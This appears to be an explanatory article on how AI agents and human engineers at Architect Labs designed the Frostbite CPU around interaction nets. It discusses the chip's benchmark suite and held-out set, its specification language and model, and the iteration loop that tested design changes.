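# How AI agents and people designed the Frostbite CPU at Architect Labs

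## What Frostbite is and what designing a CPU involves

Frostbite is a design for a general-purpose central processing unit (CPU), the part of a computer that runs programs. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced it on 18 November 2026. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the company's AI agents took the design from first idea to final chip layout. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as code editors and simulators. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, but the company reports that in simulation it delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor core.

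Ebrahim Hussain, who had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Aaditya Subedi, who had researched AI for code verification at Harvard, founded Architect Labs after meeting at Stanford. The company came out of stealth in June 2026 with $24 million of seed funding led by Kindred Ventures. In its funding announcement, it said it aimed for a "designless semiconductor industry". The phrase plays on "fabless" chip companies, which design chips and pay a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. A designless customer would bring only a computing task and get back a chip suited to it. Architect Labs itself has many human designers and credits its team with more than 80 production chips at earlier employers, so the agents worked alongside experienced chip designers.

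### The stages of CPU design

Designing a CPU involves writing a series of increasingly detailed descriptions, and different specialists usually write each one. Even an ordinary core can take a large team years, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

The first choice is the computing model, which defines what a program is and what counts as one step of running it. Product teams rarely face this choice because nearly all commercial CPUs use the same model, in which a program is a list of instructions that read and write a shared memory. The alternatives are found mostly in university research.

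The next parts of the design are the instruction set and the compiler. The instruction set, or ISA, lists the operations that software can use (add two numbers, fetch a value from memory, jump to another part of the program) and gives each one a binary code. The compiler translates a programmer's code into those operations. Because programs compiled for one instruction set will not run on another, most companies avoid inventing their own. Intel and AMD extend the x86 set, phone-chip makers license Arm's, and newcomers often adopt RISC-V, which is free to use. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns*, a chapter from a textbook preview, works through a sample brief for an AI-assisted project. The brief specifies RISC-V, a 3-watt power target and a 3-nanometre-class manufacturing process. In the chapter, the human architect's job is to decide which of these terms are fixed and which an automated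 tool may vary.

The microarchitecture is the way a chip's circuits are organised to carry out the instruction set. Two chips that run the same programs can have very different microarchitectures. They may differ in how many instructions they start per clock cycle or how much fast local memory (cache) they have. Computer architects use software models to make these choices long before anyone describes a circuit.

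Hardware engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language such as SystemVerilog. This code specifies what every storage element in the chip will hold after each clock tick. It looks like software, but the parts it describes all operate at the same time.

A separate team normally handles verification. Its engineers run test programs on a simulation of the RTL and compare the results with those of a simpler reference model. For some parts, they also prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. Verification often takes more work than writing the RTL, since a mistake that reaches manufactured chips can take months to fix and require a new set of factory masks.

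For decades, software has done synthesis, which turns the RTL into logic gates for a particular manufacturing process. Engineers set the targets for speed, area and power, read the tool's reports and change the RTL when the design misses them.

In the last stage, physical design, engineers decide where the large blocks go and direct other tools that place the gates and route the wires between them. This produces a GDS file, which holds the shapes that a factory prints onto silicon. Handing this file over to the factory is called "tape-out".

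In practice, designers often return to earlier steps. Faisal (2026), in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*, reports that Frostbite's clock speed fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. Such drops are common because synthesis uses estimates of the wiring, while the layout includes the real wires. A team that cannot accept the lower speed has to go back and change the RTL or the microarchitecture.

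Architect Labs says that its AI systems iterated autonomously over the compiler, instruction set, architecture, microarchitecture, RTL, verification and GDS. Automation is already normal in the later stages, where conventional software does most of the synthesis and layout in any chip project. Giving AI autonomy over the instruction set and architecture is more unusual. In the company's previous project, an AI accelerator named Redwood announced in August 2026, two human architects wrote the specification and the AI system built the design from it. MLSysBook's *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* likewise gives AI a bounded role in RTL and physical design, where it narrows the search and repairs limited pieces of work, and leaves the final commitment to an accountable architect.

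### Interaction nets

Frostbite differs from other CPUs at the first stage of design, the computing model. It uses interaction nets, which Yves Lafont introduced in *Interaction Nets* (1990). A program in this model is a graph, and running it means applying rules that replace small pieces of the graph with other small pieces, until no rule applies.

Huber and Yi (2025), in *An Encoding of Interaction Nets in OCaml*, give compact definitions. Every node carries a symbol, such as T for "true" or And for the logical operation. The symbol determines how many connection points, or ports, the node has. One of these is the principal port. The others, if there are any, are auxiliary ports. Each edge joins two ports, and no port takes more than one edge. When an edge joins the principal ports of two nodes, the nodes form an active pair, and only active pairs can be rewritten. For a given pair of symbols,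 a rule specifies the small net that takes the pair's place. That net must attach to exactly the edges that hung from the pair's auxiliary ports, so the rest of the graph stays as it was. (The literature calls the nodes "agents", which has nothing to do with AI agents.)

For example, in Huber and Yi's rules for And, an And node's principal port connects to its first input, and its two auxiliary ports connect to the second input and the result. If the first input is T, the result is the second input, so the rule removes the And and T nodes and joins the second input directly to the result. If the first input is F, the result is F whatever the second input is, so the rule places an F on the result and an eraser node on the second input to delete it.

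Consider the expression (T and F) and (T and T). Its net has three And nodes: a left one, a right one, and an outer one that combines their results. Two active pairs exist at the start, because the left and right nodes each face a T. The outer node must wait, since its principal port faces an auxiliary port of the left node. The run then goes as follows:

1. The left and right pairs rewrite together. The outer And now has F as its first input and T as its second.
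2. The outer And rewrites with that F. The result is F, and an eraser now faces the leftover T.
3. The eraser and the T remove each other.

That makes four rewrites in three steps. A machine that could do only one rewrite at a time might start with the left pair, then do the outer pair, then the right pair. The eraser could then be rewritten only after the right And had finished, but the answer would still be F after four rewrites.

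This holds for every interaction net because each node has a single principal port. Two active pairs could overlap only by sharing a node, and that node would need either two principal ports or two edges on one port. The definitions forbid both, so rewriting one pair cannot change, destroy or duplicate another, as *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) puts it. There must also be at most one rule for each pair of symbols, so that a pair can be rewritten in only one way. *Extending the Interaction Nets Calculus by Generic Rules* (2012) lists this condition.

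Suppose a net N contains two active pairs. Rewriting the first gives a net A, which still contains the second pair, and rewriting the second gives a net B, which still contains the first. Rewriting the remaining pair in either A or B gives the same net C. Mathematicians call this property strong confluence. By repeating the argument, one can show that if one order of rewriting ends, every order ends, and all of them reach the same final net in the same number of rewrites.

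The rule of one edge per port also explains why each value has a single owner. A value is a node, and only whatever is at the other end of its principal port's edge can use it. A program that uses a number twice must include a duplicator node to copy it, and a program that doesn't use a number must include an eraser. Lafont (1997), in *Interaction Combinators*, proved that a system with three symbols and six rules is a universal model of distributed computation. The symbols are a duplicator, an eraser and a constructor, which bundles two things into one.

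### Five queens

Architect Labs illustrates the appeal of the model with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. A C++ program tries the possible placements one at a time. The interaction net explores many branches of the search at once, because a placement that begins with a queen in one corner doesn't depend on a placement that begins elsewhere.

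The company counts 3,183 interactions, with a critical path of 262 steps. The critical path is the longest chain of rewrites in which each depends on the one before, and no amount of hardware can finish sooner than that. Dividing the total by the path gives

3,183 ÷ 262 ≈ 12.1

so about 12 rewrites are ready at each step on average. (For the And example the same sum is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3.)

Ready work comes in bunches, so 12 processing units would not necessarily finish 12 times sooner, even though the average is 12. Suppose a machine has P units, each unit does one rewrite per step, and moving data takes no time. If no unit sits idle while a pair is ready, a standard scheduling result shows that the machine needs at least the larger of 262 and 3,183/P steps, and at most 262 + (3,183 − 262)/P. Four units would need between 796 and 992 steps. Sixteen would need between 262 and 444, roughly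 7 to 12 times faster than a single unit. These figures describe the puzzle under ideal conditions and don't measure how fast Frostbite runs it.

A search puzzle is also well suited to parallel execution. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* reports that some nets have hundreds of thousands of active pairs at once, while others are inherently sequential. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, writing it as a net does not make it parallel.

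### How a conventional CPU finds parallel work

A conventional CPU receives the same puzzle in the form of a long list of instructions. The compiler worked out which instructions depend on which, but the list does not record this directly, so a fast modern core works it out again while the program runs. The core reads ahead, often by hundreds of instructions, compares the storage locations that each one reads and writes, and starts any instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. Engineers call this out-of-order execution.

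Out-of-order execution requires a good deal of extra work. To read ahead, the core has to guess which way each branch in the program will go and discard work after a wrong guess. It also has to check that no memory read ran before an earlier write to the same address. It then has to release the results in the original order, so that the program behaves as if its instructions had run in order. The circuits that do this take up chip area and use power. Simpler in-order cores leave most of them out but spend more time waiting.

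Reading ahead also finds only parallel work that is nearby in the list, and two branches of a large search can be much further apart. To run them on separate cores, a programmer usually has to divide the program into threads and protect any shared data with locks. The hardware also has to keep the cores' cached copies of memory consistent.

Architect Labs argues that interaction nets remove the need for both kinds of machinery. The graph keeps its dependencies, so the hardware doesn't have to rediscover them, and a value with a single owner can stay in a small memory beside the circuit that will use it. The company qualifies these advantages with "in theory", and the caution is fair, because a chip for interaction nets has its own bookkeeping. It must store the graph, find the active pairs, make the copies that single ownership requires and pass work between its units. Measurements are needed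 to show whether this adds less overhead than the conventional machinery.

Other people had made the case for such a chip before Frostbite. The developer nilscrm argued that ordinary processors run interaction nets badly because the rewriting jumps around memory in patterns that make their caches ineffective. nilscrm proposed a machine with many cores that stores values as close as possible to where it uses them. Because conventional chips have decades of engineering behind them, the developer expected the first gains to come in programs whose parallel work is irregular, such as route planning and sparse graph problems. According to the investor F4 Fund, the startup Tendrils Compute is designing a general-purpose architecture on the same principle.

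The company says Frostbite began with "zero architectural priors". TechSpot takes this to mean that the agents had no existing design to build on, which seems right. The phrase cannot mean that the central idea was new, because the computing model and the proposal to build processors around it were already public.

### Vine and the layout of the chip

Programs for Frostbite are written in Vine, a language developed by Cambridge-based Tendrils Compute. Vine's repository describes it as experimental. It has the usual loops, if-else statements and numbers, and it borrows much of its syntax from the established language Rust. InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025) describes the compiler's stages. The compiler parses the source code, checks the types, reduces loops and branches to a simpler intermediate form, and emits a net in Ivy, a low-level language of interaction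 combinators like Lafont's. Ivy programs usually run on a virtual machine, software that performs the rewrites on a conventional computer, whereas Frostbite is meant to perform them in circuits.

TechSpot reports that existing x86 and Arm software will not run on the chip, so someone with a working C++ program would first have to rewrite it in Vine. In Vine, the programmer does not have to mark which parts can run together, and Architect Labs stresses that nobody rewrote the five-queens program to make it parallel.

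The design has 16 small processing units, or tiles, in a four-by-four grid. A two-by-two block of tiles forms a quad, which also contains four nodes of shared cache. Faisal says one quad takes up 0.792 square millimetres on a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several steps behind the newest.

Dosi (2026) emphasises in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* that Frostbite exists only as a model and a 7-nanometre layout. Every published measurement comes from simulation. According to TechSpot, Architect Labs next plans to let the public run programs on a version of Frostbite hosted on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture to imitate other circuits.

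## What people decided: the goal and the 25 test programs

People at Architect Labs decided what they wanted from a chip before the agents began exploring designs. The company writes that it set out to learn whether its AI systems and tools could lead to a "novel hardware discovery that radically outperforms human-made designs". A RISC-V core that used ten percent less power than its rivals would not have met that goal, even though it would have been a respectable product and run existing software.

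The company mostly measures "outperforms" as performance per watt. Performance means runs of a program per second, and a watt is one joule per second, so performance per watt is runs per joule. A chip that takes twice as long to run a program but draws a quarter of the power scores twice as high. This measure tends to favour many small, slow units over one very fast unit. A team that wanted to get a single result as quickly as possible would have picked a different measure and probably ended up with a different chip.

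Architect Labs also wanted a general-purpose CPU, so it needed more than one task as a target. The company acted as its own customer and supplied 25 small test programs as workloads. TechSpot states that people chose what the chip should be good at by selecting these programs.

### Five ways a program can expose its work

Test suites for processors often group programs by field, such as graphics or finance, or by whether they mainly use whole numbers or fractions. Architect Labs grouped its programs by how they expose their work, meaning how much of it can run at the same time and when it becomes available. It used five categories:

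- **Parallel** programs offer many independent pieces at once. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications, and none of them needs the result of another.
- **Staged** programs work in rounds. A fast Fourier transform of 1,024 points has ten rounds of 512 small operations. The operations within a round are independent, but each round needs the results of the one before.
- **Sequential** programs are long chains. An example is the biquad, a filter common in audio equipment, which computes each output *y* from recent inputs *x* and its own last two outputs: *y*ₜ = *b*₀*x*ₜ + *b*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*x*ₜ₋₂ − *a*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ − *a*₂*y*ₜ₋₂. Calculated this way, the thousandth output has to wait for the 999th, and extra processing units can help only within a single step.
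- **Branching** programs choose what to do next according to the data. A program that reads JSON, a common text format for data, does one thing after a quotation mark and another after a bracket, and it cannot know which is coming.
- **Recursive** programs call themselves on smaller versions of the same problem. The textbook way to compute the 20th Fibonacci number makes 21,891 calls, but no chain of nested calls is longer than 20, so most of the work could overlap.

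The grouping makes sense for a general-purpose chip. If every program were like matrix multiplication, the agents could have done very well with a grid of multipliers that was useless for reading a text file. The sequential and branching programs penalise that kind of design. They also suit interaction nets least, since the main attraction of interaction nets is parallel work. The company therefore included hard cases as well as easy ones.

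Some programs would fit in more than one category. A random forest, for example, classifies data by a vote among many decision trees. Each tree branches on the data, which is presumably why the company lists random forest under branching, but the trees don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once.

| Category | Program | What it does | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | gemm | Multiplies two matrices | Search |
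| Parallel | chacha20 | Encrypts data with the ChaCha20 cipher | Search |
| Parallel | spmv | Multiplies a mostly empty (sparse) matrix by a vector | Search |
| Parallel | conv2d | Filters a grid of values such as an image | Held-out |
| Parallel | radixsort | Sorts numbers digit by digit | Held-out |
| Parallel | pca | Principal component analysis: finds the directions in which data vary most | Held-out, added later |
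| Staged | fft | Fast Fourier transform: splits a signal into its frequencies | Search |
| Staged | binomial | Probably prices a financial option by working back through a tree of possible prices | Search |
| Staged | lcs | Finds the longest common subsequence of two sequences | Held-out |
| Staged | bfs | Breadth-first search: explores a network outward from a starting point | Held-out |
| Staged | "emeans" | Probably k-means, which sorts data points into clusters | Held-out |
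| Staged | lu solve | Solves linear equations by splitting a matrix into two triangular ones | Held-out, added later |
| Staged | fea | Finite element analysis: simulates an object, such as a loaded beam, as many small pieces | Held-out, added later |
| Sequential | biquad | Filters a signal | Search |
| Sequential | sha256 | Computes a fixed-length fingerprint of a message | Search |
| Sequential | huffman | Huffman coding, a compression method that gives frequent symbols short codes | Held-out |
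| Sequential | kalman | Kalman filter: tracks something, such as a position, from noisy measurements | Held-out, added later |
| Branching | json | Handles JSON text | Search |
| Branching | randomforest | Classifies data by a vote of decision trees | Held-out |
| Branching | lz4 | Decompresses data in the LZ4 format | Held-out, added later |
| Recursive | mergesort | Sorts by halving a list, sorting the halves and merging them | Search |
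| Recursive | nqueens | Places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another | Search |
| Recursive | quicksort | Sorts by splitting a list around a chosen value | Held-out |
| Recursive | kdtree | Uses a tree that divides up points in space | Held-out |
| Recursive | fib | Computes Fibonacci numbers | Held-out |

The name "emeans" comes from the text description of the company's own table of programs and is probably a slip for k-means. K-means alternates between assigning every point to its nearest cluster centre and moving the centres, which matches the repeated rounds of the staged category. TechSpot and Faisal don't mention the program, so the identification is based on the similar name and the match with the category.

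The suite consists of short computing routines, many of them familiar from textbooks. None resembles larger software that CPUs run, such as operating systems, databases and web browsers. Some of the programs are also better as tests than as software. One finds the 20th Fibonacci number with 21,891 recursive calls, although a simple loop could do it with 19 additions. The recursive version tests how well a chip handles new work that keeps appearing in an unpredictable tree.

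### The search set and the held-out set

The agents could tune the design on ten of the programs. The company kept the other 15 back until the final evaluation, to check that the design would also work for programs it "was never tuned on". If an agent knows how much fast memory a sorting program needs, it can give each tile just that much, and the design's score on that program will then be a poor guide to how well it runs others.

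Every category has programs in both sets. Mergesort, for example, is in the search set, and quicksort is in the held-out set. The evaluation therefore covers new programs of familiar kinds, but not kinds outside the five categories. The agents could tune on three parallel programs but only one branching program, the JSON one, so they had little evidence of whether a change helped branching code in general. The queens puzzle, which Architect Labs uses to illustrate interaction nets, is also in the search set.

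In the abstract of its post, the company calls the suite "25 initially chosen workloads", but in its account of the process it says it created the two sets and "later" added five more practical workloads to the held-out set: the Kalman filter, principal component analysis, finite element analysis, the LU solve and LZ4 decompression. Without these five, there are 20 programs, ten in each set. "Initially" is therefore accurate only if it means something like "before the final evaluation".

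The agents cannot have tuned the design on programs that nobody had added yet, so the five later additions are in one way the best-protected part of the test. But someone who knows where a design does well can choose new programs that suit it, even without meaning to. This worry mostly goes away if the company picked the five before it had seen any held-out results, and without much regard to how the design was doing on the search set. We can't tell from the word "later" whether it did, but there is no sign that the company chose them to make the chip look good.

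The five additions made the suite more realistic. Engineers use Kalman filters in navigation and finite element analysis in structural design, while the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard has few practical uses. The additions also gave the suite more numerical work, since four of them consist largely of matrix calculations. None of the five is recursive, and only LZ4 is a branching program.

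### Programs at one sixty-fourth of the size

The FFT, radix sort and LU routines are based on those in SPLASH-2, a set of parallel benchmark programs that researchers at Stanford published in the 1990s for studying computers whose processors share memory. The only LU program in the final suite is the LU solve, which presumably uses the SPLASH-2 routine to split the matrix.

Architect Labs made all three 64 times smaller than the originals, because at regular sizes "they are not suitable for exploratory work". Simulating every circuit in a chip is far slower than running the chip, which matters when agents try hundreds of changes. Suppose a simulator gets through 10,000 clock cycles per second. One second of work on a 500 MHz chip is 500 million cycles, which would take almost 14 hours to simulate. A program with a sixty-fourth of the work would take about 13 minutes.

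Shrinking a program can also change what it tests. SPLASH-2's standard FFT has 65,536 points. If the factor of 64 applies to the amount of data, Frostbite's version has 1,024. At 16 bytes per point, the data would shrink from about a megabyte to 16 kilobytes, which would fit in the fast memory beside a small core. The small version would then barely use the connection to main memory, which often limits a full-sized FFT. LU's arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so cutting a 512-by-512 matrix to 64-by-64 leaves 1/64 of the numbers but only 1/512 of the arithmetic. Fixed overhead, such as starting the program and dividing up the work, then takes up a larger part of the run.

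It is hard to tell which chip the small data favors. The reference core benefits from it too, because its caches work best when all the data fits. But the case for Frostbite depends heavily on keeping values in small local memories, and programs this small don't show what happens when those memories fill up. Scaling down is normal in architecture research and was sensible for the search. A few full-size runs would have made the final evaluation more informative, if the company could spare the simulation time.

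### How a list of programs steers a search

The choice of test programs can determine which circuit design scores best. Faisal reports that the company's headline figure is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. Suppose the agents used the same kind of average over the search set to compare two rough designs, A with many small units and B with one large unit. A is four times as efficient as B on parallel, staged and recursive programs, and half as efficient on sequential and branching ones.

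The search set has seven programs of the sorts that suit A and three of the sorts that suit B. A's average score relative to B is

(4⁷ × 0.5³)^(1/10) = 2^1.1 ≈ 2.14

so the agents would keep A and drop B. If people had chosen three programs of the sorts that suit A and seven that suit B, the result would have been

(4³ × 0.5⁷)^(1/10) = 2^−0.1 ≈ 0.93

and B would have won. The agents could have been equally capable and equally free in both cases. These scores are invented, but the seven-to-three split is the real one, and it gives an advantage to architectures that are good at finding parallel work.

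The categories themselves may have influenced the agents' search. A team that sorts programs by how they expose their work has already decided that this property matters most. Agents searching the research literature for a machine that can handle all five kinds are likely to come across interaction nets, where the program itself records which pieces are independent. If the team had sorted the suite by memory use, the agents might have turned to new kinds of cache instead. This is speculation, but people routinely shape the results of automated searches in this way.

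Researchers have begun to treat such choices as the main part of the human job. In *Architecture 2.0*, Janapa Reddi argues that architects increasingly design the loop that "produces, evaluates, rejects, and justifies the artifact". Outsiders may be unable to see how such a loop reached its result, according to an article in Computer Architecture Today. An AI system can change its code, simulator settings, test programs and selection criteria at machine speed, often in response to the same evaluation that is later used to support its claims. Unless somebody deliberately keeps a record, only a mechanism and a score remain. The people at Architect Labs chose the test programs themselves and held 15 back, so that choice was not left to the agents. They also left an unusually clear record of it, since anyone can look at the list and disagree with it.

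### "Zero architectural priors"

Architect Labs' phrase borrows a term from statistics, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. TechSpot takes the phrase to mean that the agents had no starting design. On that reading, it describes a real difference from Redwood, because people specified Redwood's architecture, while the agents had to come up with Frostbite's themselves. Faisal reports the company's position that no human wrote the architecture, and nothing about the choice of test programs contradicts this.

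In a broader sense, the phrase is wrong. The agents began with a goal that required novelty, ten programs to tune on and a view about which differences between programs mattered. They could read decades of published research, including the work on interaction nets, and for that idea they could use the compiler and virtual machine in Vine's repository. An agent could write a test program in Vine, run it on an ordinary computer and count the rewrites before anyone designed a circuit. Many other unconventional models of computing have no maintained language, so testing them would have taken far more effort.

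The agents could change this software, since Architect Labs lists the compiler among the things its AI systems iterated over. In the same post, the company writes that AI systems can design hardware and software together "given the correct freedom and guardrails". The goal and the test programs were such guardrails, so "no starting design" would have been a more accurate description than "zero priors".

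### Who "we" refers to

The other decisions are harder to attribute, because Architect Labs uses "we" in more than one way. When the company writes that "we were surprised" by features of the finished design, it must mean the people looking at the AI systems' work. But when it writes that "we" got from the idea of a workload to a finished chip layout, it must be including the AI systems, which it says did most of that work.

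The sentences about test programs look like the first kind. In them, "we" decided to look at different ways of exposing work, created the two sets and added the five later programs. TechSpot confirms that people selected the programs. It doesn't explicitly say that people also divided them into the two sets, but the agents doing the tuning can hardly have done it, since they were not supposed to see the held-out programs. People must also have helped choose the reference core, since the company gives legal reasons for not naming it.

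It is less clear whether people or agents did some of the other work. Agents could have written the 25 programs in Vine, or decided how far to shrink them. According to Faisal, "the team" built the specification language ASL and wrote the chip model Arcmodel in it, and "the company" considered 58 design ideas and kept 37. But a team at a company that builds AI design tools may have had agents do this work. A person might have approved each of the 37 ideas, or the agents might have kept whatever passed a test. TechSpot says the team deleted the agents' first specification. A person may have read it and judged it useless, which would be an engineering decision, or may only have removed a file that the agents no longer used.

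Architect Labs was more specific about people's part in Redwood, giving enough detail for a rough estimate of the human labour involved. According to its press release for that chip, two human architects worked on the project, which went from specification to verified design in under two weeks. The company also said that after a change to the high-level specification, the system could produce new, verified hardware in under 48 hours, except for some whole-chip runs that depended on the speed of conventional design tools.

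The press reports on Frostbite, from TechSpot and Faisal, don't give the number of people who worked on it, the AI models the agents used, the computing cost or the length of the project. According to its caption and text description, the company's timeline figure shows key events, the stages of work from the first proposal onwards, and the worktrees (separate working copies of the code) that the agents created in each stage. Neither includes team size, human approvals, models, cost or total duration.

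According to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (2026), Architect Labs had about 18 people in June 2026, divided between machine learning and hardware, so the Frostbite team was probably small for a CPU project. The announcements of Redwood and Frostbite were 83 days apart, but work on the two chips may well have overlapped, so Frostbite may have taken longer than that.

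## How the agents worked, from research papers to chip layout

Architect Labs writes that the agents began by going through research papers and existing benchmarks, then built Python models to compare broad ideas for the chip. They narrowed these ideas down to one, interaction nets, and described it in a 141-page PDF.

A model at this stage normally contains no circuits. It counts what a chip would have to do to run a program and multiplies each count by an assumed cost. For energy, the calculation looks like this:

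*E* = *n*₁*e*₁ + *n*₂*e*₂ + … + *Pt*

Each *n* is the number of events of one kind, such as rewrites of the graph or transfers of data between tiles, and each *e* is the energy one such event uses. *P* is the power the chip draws even when idle, and *t* is the running time. An agent can write a model like this in minutes, so it is a quick way to compare very different chips.

The results are only as good as the assumed costs. Suppose a program needs 10 million rewrites at 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each and 2 million transfers at 2 picojoules each. Leaving out idle power, the model gives 44 microjoules. If a transfer really costs 10 picojoules, the true figure is 60. The same error can also reverse a decision. An idea that avoids one rewrite by adding one transfer seems to save 2 picojoules, when it really wastes 6. (These numbers are only an illustration. The published accounts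 don't give the ones in the agents' models.)

The accounts also don't list the concepts that the agents rejected, so it's hard to judge how widely they searched. For example, researchers have studied dataflow machines, which start each operation as soon as its inputs arrive, since the 1970s. If the agents modelled one and found it worse, that would be a good argument for interaction nets, but if they never tried one, they may have settled on the first good idea they found.

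### The 141-page specification

The PDF covered the proposed programming model, the runtime (which manages a program while it runs) and the chip's main blocks. It also included the agents' findings, requirements and experiments to that point. Architect Labs describes it as a starting point that was "nowhere near the final architecture".

The team deleted it once the agents had produced the first RTL. TechSpot writes that many of its numbers were "physically impossible". ITBear's *AI自研CPU架构Frostbite 模拟能效达4.59倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, says a little more mildly that many of the numbers and estimates were too far from what a physical chip could achieve.

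Neither report gives an example of how such a number could arise, but a plan might give each tile a memory that can answer four requests in the same clock cycle, while allowing only the area of a simple memory. Engineers can build such a memory, but every extra connection adds wires to each memory cell in both directions, so the area of a cell grows roughly with the square of the number of connections. A memory with four connections could be more than ten times as large as the simple one. The tile would then no longer fit in its space, and the wires across it would be too long for the planned clock speed.

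Early estimates are usually better for ranking ideas than for predicting results. If a model shows half the true energy use for every candidate, the best candidate still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when the errors are larger for one kind of design. This is a risk for a chip made of many small tiles, because it depends heavily on the wires between them, and their energy use is hard to estimate before there is a layout. The final chip does use interaction nets, but nothing in the reports suggests that the agents went back to the rejected concepts with corrected numbers, so we don't know whether interaction nets would have ranked first again.

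Human engineers would probably have revised the document instead of deleting it. One likely reason for the difference is that an AI agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier work and learns about the project from its files. An agent could easily copy an outdated figure from an official-looking specification back into the design. The agents could also write another document quickly, so the company lost little by deleting this one.

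### Why the agents stopped writing specifications in English

ITBear reports that after the deletion, the agents switched from English to ASL, the company's own specification language, to describe the hardware. Faisal says the company wanted to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous specifications.

Ambiguity causes more trouble when many agents work in parallel. For example, the sentence "An idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour" doesn't specify which neighbour the tile tries first, how much work it takes, or what happens if two idle tiles try to take the same piece. One agent might design the sending side assuming that the receiver confirms each transfer, while another designs a receiver that never does. Both designs fit the sentence, but the circuits don't work together. Writing the specification in a formal language forces the writer to settle these points, or at least makes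 the gaps easier to find.

Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, had a similar problem long before AI agents. Its engineers described what each instruction does in pseudocode, which looks like a program but is meant for human readers. According to a blog post by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, nobody had ever tried to run this pseudocode, and it turned out to be full of trivial syntax errors. A machine could not read past these errors as Arm's engineers had been doing.

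Arm's specification language has the same initials as Architect Labs' own. Reid writes in *Arm Architecture Specification Language (ASL)* that the language grew out of Arm's old pseudocode, which Arm had to fix along the way. For its first 20 to 25 years, Arm wrote specifications to document processors its engineers had already built. It now writes and tests the specifications before implementation starts, and has used them to check its processors formally. Architect Labs made the same change during one project.

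### Arcmodel, the fast model of the whole chip

Arcmodel is a model, written in ASL, of the entire Frostbite system. It imitates what the chip does, so an agent can run a test program on it before anyone has described the circuits. Faisal credits the model to the "team", but ITBear says the AI agents wrote it, so the team probably had agents do the work.

ITBear reports that Arcmodel runs about 200 times faster than an RTL simulation. A higher-level model can leave out individual storage elements and track larger things, such as which tile holds which part of the graph.

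Faster simulation lets the agents test more ideas. If an RTL simulation of one small program takes 13 minutes, as in the earlier example, running ten programs for each of 58 ideas would take more than five days on one machine. At 200 times the speed, it would take about 38 minutes. In practice, the agents would have tried several versions of most ideas and used many machines, but the 200-fold difference in speed would be the same.

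Arcmodel was fast, but its power estimates did not match the circuit at first. According to ITBear, they were off by nearly 250%, and automatic iteration brought the error down to within 5%. Unless the company calculated the error in an unusual way, the early estimates were probably too high, at almost three and a half times the correct value, because an estimate of power can't be more than 100% too low.

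Such a correction usually works by fitting the assumed costs to measurements of a more detailed design. In the example above, there are two unknown costs, *r* for a rewrite and *x* for a transfer. The first program needs 10 million rewrites and 2 million transfers, and a detailed simulation puts its energy at 60 microjoules. A second program with 4 million rewrites and 8 million transfers uses 96. This gives two equations:

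10*r* + 2*x* = 60
4*r* + 8*x* = 96

The solution is *r* = 4 and *x* = 10 picojoules. A real chip has many more kinds of events, and the equations never fit perfectly, so software searches for the energy values that leave the smallest error.

The 5% figure must be a comparison between Arcmodel and a more detailed calculation, because there is no chip to measure. If that calculation leaves something out, Arcmodel can agree with it almost exactly and still be wrong about a real chip. MLSysBook similarly warns that an automated search must not treat a quick estimate of average power as the evidence needed to commit to a design. That evidence includes sustained heat and "signoff", the detailed checks engineers run before sending a layout to the factory.

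### The iteration loop

With ASL and Arcmodel in place, large numbers of agents could work on the design at once. Each change went roughly through these steps:

1. An agent proposes a change and makes it in its own worktree, where it can't disturb the files that other agents are using.
2. The changed specification has to pass a check.
3. The agent runs test programs on the fast model. A change that makes the chip slower or less efficient can stop here.
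4. The change becomes an actual circuit.
5. A power measurement on that circuit shows whether the gain is real. The project then keeps the change or drops it.

ITBear describes the last four steps and reports that every change had to pass all of these checks to stay in the design. The worktrees appear in Architect Labs' timeline of the project. The steps run roughly from fastest to slowest, which saves a lot of computing time. Translating a circuit into gates and simulating its power can take hours, so it makes sense to do this only for changes that have already done well on the model.

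The timeline has a stage named "alignment" between the first exploration and the later iteration. The name presumably refers to making the specification, the model and the circuit agree, and probably not to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Agents working in parallel may also find improvements that overlap, a problem that a single designer would not have. Suppose one agent gives each tile a larger memory and another finds a way to store the graph in less space. Each change may save 5% when tested against the old design, but together they may save hardly more than 5%, since a compact graph no longer needs the larger memory. Somebody has to test the combination before the project keeps both. The press reports don't describe how Architect Labs did this.

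*Architectural Claims and Design Loops* argues that designers have always worked in loops of measuring and revising, but that AI systems can now run the steps themselves. It predicts different failures as a result, because people drift slowly into a bad design, whereas an automated loop can fail quickly and badly once its ways of rejecting candidates break down. Frostbite's early power estimates show how this might happen. If the model makes transfers between tiles appear to use almost no power, agents will keep finding changes that add transfers, and every one will score well. This can happen without the agents trying to cheat, because the search finds whatever the model gets wrong, which is a good reason to measure the circuit before keeping a change.

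### Fifty-eight ideas, 37 kept

Architect Labs tried 58 optimisations and kept 37, or 64%. That is a high share for an automated search, in which most candidates usually fail. The company had probably discarded many weaker ideas before it started counting, so that the 58 were ones that already looked promising. It is hard to believe that swarms of agents considered only 58 ideas over a whole project, although Faisal writes that the company "considered" 58, which could mean that the search was smaller and more careful. The share is therefore weak evidence of how good the agents' ideas were.

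Thirty-seven small improvements can add up to a large one. If each made the chip 2% more efficient and the gains multiplied, the chip would be about twice as efficient (1.02³⁷ ≈ 2.08). The reports don't include the actual gains, which were surely uneven.

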